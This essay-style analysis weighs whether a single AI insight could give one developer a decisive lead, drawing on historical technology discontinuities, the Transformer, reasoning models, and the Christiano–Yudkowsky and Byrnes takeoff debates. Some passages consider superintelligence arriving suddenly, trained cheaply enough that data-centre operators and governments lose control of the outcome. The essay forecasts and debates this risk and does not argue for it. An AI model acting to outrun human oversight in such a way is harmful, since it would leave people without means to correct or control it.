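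AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for speed than for size or lead. We can't tell from its sharp rise in playing strength how much came from the insight, because DeepMind also had unusual hardware. Yudkowsky himself suggests that if nobody else could build the program, the reason was either Google's specialized chips or DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas. A lead in one board game is also much narrower than the lead across the whole economy that Hanson doubts.

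In *How Different AGI Software*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked those who disagree with him for a formal dataset of software projects and innovations showing that some kinds of AI program have broader scope and gains that come in larger jumps. He added that the chance of one small team racing ahead isn't zero. The benchmark records and speed contests provide part of such a dataset, but little information about economic scope.

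### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The investigation called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

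*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies 63 events that each produced a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress on some measure. Ten of the jumps were robust and worth more than a century of progress, five were robust and worth 10 to 100 years, and the other 48 were departures from trends that were too unclear to judge. The ten large ones include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, and nuclear weapons. Explosives had improved about fourfold per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years, and nuclear weapons then improved on them by a factor of more than 2,000.

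These technologies are not typical, because the researchers searched for likely jumps, partly through public suggestions, and only then chose measures on which to test them. Of the 38 trends they examined, 12 (32%) contained a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. On average, such jumps accounted for 16% of a trend's progress on a logarithmic scale.

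This history is hard to turn into a forecast because the same cases give very different estimates when jumps are counted per year and per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps per year, which implies a chance of about 1% per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, so a field that set five records a year would have about an even chance of a jump within a decade. The estimates differ so much because some of the trends cover thousands of years with few records, whereas AI benchmarks can have several records in a single year.

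The absence of jumps in AI is also weak evidence against a sudden jump in efficiency. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in either chess ratings or AlexNet's ImageNet result, though it had only two earlier years of ImageNet results for comparison. If efficiency doubles every eight months, ten years of progress is a 33,000-fold gain. An insight worth 100 times the compute would be dramatic for the industry but still fall well below that threshold.

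AI Impacts also found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker can process in a day. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of the trend in size, but it ran at a loss for years. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but a jump in one benchmark may similarly overstate how much more useful an AI system has become.

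### How much time a gain is worth

A more useful scale for AI is the time other developers would need to get the same benefit by ordinary means. If efficiency or compute grows by a factor r each year, a gain of g is worth

years = ln(g) / ln(r)

The table assumes that the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year and that efficiency grows threefold a year, as in the central estimates for language-model pretraining. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year.

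| Gain from one insight | Years of scaling (5-fold) | Years of efficiency progress (3-fold) | Years of both (15-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

A tenfold gain is very large compared with past gains, but it equals less than a year and a half of compute scaling. Against rivals whose methods are also improving, it gives a lead of about ten months. If everyone continues at the same pace and nobody copies the insight, the discoverer keeps that lead indefinitely.

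The same insight would be a bigger jump if growth in compute slowed. If compute only doubled each year, a tenfold efficiency gain would equal 3.3 years of scaling. Rapid scaling makes any single insight less important, because rivals can soon match it by buying more compute.

### How the Transformer's advantage arrived

The Transformer is the strongest candidate for a large insight in language modelling. Ho and colleagues estimated that it brought a seven- to tenfold gain, which equals 1.2 to 1.4 years of scaling training compute fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 training budgets, which would equal 2.7 years.

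If their 352-fold estimate for 2023 budgets is right, the advantage grew gradually through scaling by another 4.6-fold over six years, or about 29% a year.

The Transformer didn't give its inventors a lasting lead either. Most of them worked at Google, and they published the design in 2017. OpenAI used it for GPT-2 less than two years later. The outcome might have been different if Google had kept the design secret, so this history is better evidence about the effect of publishing than about whether a large insight can give a lasting lead.

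### How quickly reasoning models spread

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, this version scored at the 62nd percentile of human contestants on competitive programming problems, while GPT-4o had scored at the 11th.

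Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this advance in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it would need about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two companies' models, their central estimate of this multiple was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

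A tenfold gain is equivalent to 1.4 years of scaling, but only part of it reduces the compute needed for training. Ho and Berg compared versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attribute roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to reasoning training and half to longer thinking when the model answers, which is a factor of about three each. Longer thinking uses extra compute on every question, and it made Claude's output 10 to 20 times longer. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

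The estimate could also be too low. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, but the curve is drawn as if all of their improvement came from compute. It therefore understates how much compute would be needed to match o1 without new methods. On the other hand, the tests were well suited to reasoning models, because a program can easily check the answers. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

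Other companies followed within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. DeepSeek must have had a working reasoning model earlier, since Ho and Berg note that it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, partly on the outputs of an early version of R1. That puts DeepSeek at most about three months behind OpenAI's release. Some of this work may have been independent rather than copied. OpenAI's private lead may also have been longer, because we can't tell from release dates when its researchers first had the method working.

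The change looks more like an acceleration than a single step. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. After one year at the faster pace, the best models were ten to eleven months ahead of the old trend. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because o1 was released five months later.

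Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration on three of four measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Scores on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, improved steadily. That measure had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Leads among released models have remained short. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At 15 points a year, that is a lead of less than two months. The estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also imply short leads. At the headline rate of 60-fold a year, the compute needed to match an existing model falls tenfold in about seven months. At the study's median rate of 16-fold a year, the same fall takes about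 ten months. But those rates come from a period when followers could read about many of the leaders' methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A laboratory that used a new method only internally would be much harder to catch.

### Christiano's case for continuity

In a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that jumps should stay modest because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the economy, so the final step would not shock an unprepared world.

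Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but doubts that they will have nearly the same effect. He argues that AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go performance. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but it had no practical use at that point. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact.

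Christiano answers the last example by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly. He argues that progress is more likely to be smooth on a measure that people are trying hard to improve. Yudkowsky replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science or engineering either, yet a small change in design enabled them to do both. He concludes that such changes must exist, whatever developers are aiming for.

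In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) tested this disagreement on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play. Yudkowsky first thought that it falsified Christiano's view. An outside estimate put its sample efficiency at about four times that of MuZero, the program it modified. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain wasn't astonishing. MuZero hadn't held the record on this test, few people were working on the test, and combining two earlier methods would probably have beaten the record.

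Christiano would be surprised by a giant jump on a problem where many people are already making steady progress, and he thinks many people will usually be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He agrees that his view depends on the path to transformative AI being at least as crowded as language modelling was in 2021. A major commercial application that came from a clever insight in a neglected field would seriously challenge his view. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive work could happen in a neglected field, as it did with EfficientZero.

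Reasoning models are a partial test of Christiano's conditions. Language modelling was one of the most crowded and best-funded fields in technology in 2024, yet a large insight produced a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Competition probably helps explain why the discoverer's public lead lasted only months.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden new paradigm

Byrnes thinks this whole record concerns the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He expects that someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. In his view, the brain proves that such an algorithm exists, and it must be fairly simple because its design fits in the human genome.

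Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow within two years, after 0 to 30 person-years of further research. A single training run might take the AI from unimpressive to superintelligent. He guesses that training would need about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups could attempt it, and neither the operators of large data centres nor the governments watching them would have much control over the outcome.

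Part of his reasoning comes from the history of algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he favours the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their approach allows with the available data and hardware, over the view that thousands of person-years of work gradually uncover improvements worth many orders of magnitude. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes improvements in data, engineering for particular hardware, and methods for handling long passages.

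If fields reach their ceilings quickly, we can learn little from smooth progress within one approach about what happens when a new approach replaces it. The new one would also improve rapidly to its own ceiling, which might be far higher. Byrnes expects this to happen especially fast with brain-like AI, because researchers could test ideas quickly with cheap training runs and would not need to collect vast amounts of text.

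Other records fit Byrnes's view less well. Vondele estimates that chess software became 400 times as efficient between 2010 and 2022, although people had been writing chess programs for decades. Image classification became 44 times as efficient in the seven years after AlexNet, but Byrnes says he hasn't checked that case. He can set aside some late gains as changes of approach, but the more gains he sets aside, the harder it is to test his claim about ceilings. He himself doesn't regard the analogy with language models as very strong evidence.

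He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where they would be extremely profitable. The exceptions he gives include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He argues that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, and compares the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not found despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to help in the search only as ordinary research tools, like a programming library. If they could find the new algorithm largely by themselves, several laboratories with similar systems might find it at about the same time.

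A follower of Christiano would object that the first version of any new algorithm will be inefficient, so someone could run it on a very large cluster and get useful but unimpressive results long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. Byrnes replies that something would have to slow progress between those two points, and he can't see what it would be. He also thinks a new approach would attract little attention or money until it could do things that language models can't.

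The first non-stop transatlantic flight had a similar history. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until one could cover the distance. In 1919 a plane crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once. A new kind of AI might likewise improve for years in small experiments and then appear suddenly on benchmarks, with plenty of warning for its developers but almost none for anyone else.

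### How few paradigm changes the record contains

The available data can't settle whether Byrnes is right, because they contain so few changes of the kind he has in mind. The study of image networks begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out the gain from AlexNet. The language-model record includes the Transformer and reasoning models, but even these kept most of the existing methods. We can't predict how large the next change of approach will be from hundreds of small improvements within an existing approach.

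AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models could be counted as three paradigm changes, and none of them left one developer years ahead of everyone else. Even if 63% of paradigm changes produced such a lead, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three, so we can't rule out from this record that more than half of them do. It is also unclear whether these three are comparable to a change to a brain-like algorithm.

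### Insights that look weak in small experiments

Scale-dependence also makes the chance of a sudden jump harder to judge. It made past progress smoother. When researchers introduced the Transformer, nobody was training models near today's size, so its full advantage could appear only as budgets grew. A method discovered now could have its full effect in the first large run.

For example, suppose a method's gain is 1 at 10^17 FLOPs and grows in proportion to compute^0.2. A university group working at that scale would see no benefit and might abandon the method. At 10^26 FLOPs, which the largest training runs have probably passed, the gain would be about 63-fold, equal to 2.6 years of compute growth at fivefold a year.

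A well-funded laboratory would probably notice the trend first, because laboratories routinely test methods at several sizes before a big run. The gain would be 2.5-fold at 10^19 FLOPs and 6.3-fold at 10^21, a hundred-thousandth of the largest budget, so the laboratory would have some warning. Outsiders would have no warning and would be least able to reproduce the result, because the advantage would be small at any scale they could afford. This is the most plausible way for a single insight within the current paradigm to produce a large, fast gain that is hard to copy. The extrapolation could also fail, since many published gains shrink as models grow.

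### Published probabilities

Few people have estimated the chance of a sudden jump, and their estimates refer to different events. Christiano, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as the heir to Hanson's gradualism, still gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A fast takeoff in this sense could come from many improvements in quick succession, so one in three is not his probability for a single decisive insight.

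He also guessed that jumps like EfficientZero might account for more than 10% of progress in a neglected field. If DeepMind had already tried hard to improve sample efficiency on those games and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size a 10 to 20% chance of big progress.

Yudkowsky gives no comparable figure, but he considers it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling of world output will come first. Byrnes's central expectation is that a new kind of superintelligence will arrive suddenly. He suggests human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away, but says nobody really knows. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and suggest that the acceleration could come from AI speeding up AI research. Tadepalli's 49% figure for that process isn't meant as a probability, and his model doesn't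 include large single insights.
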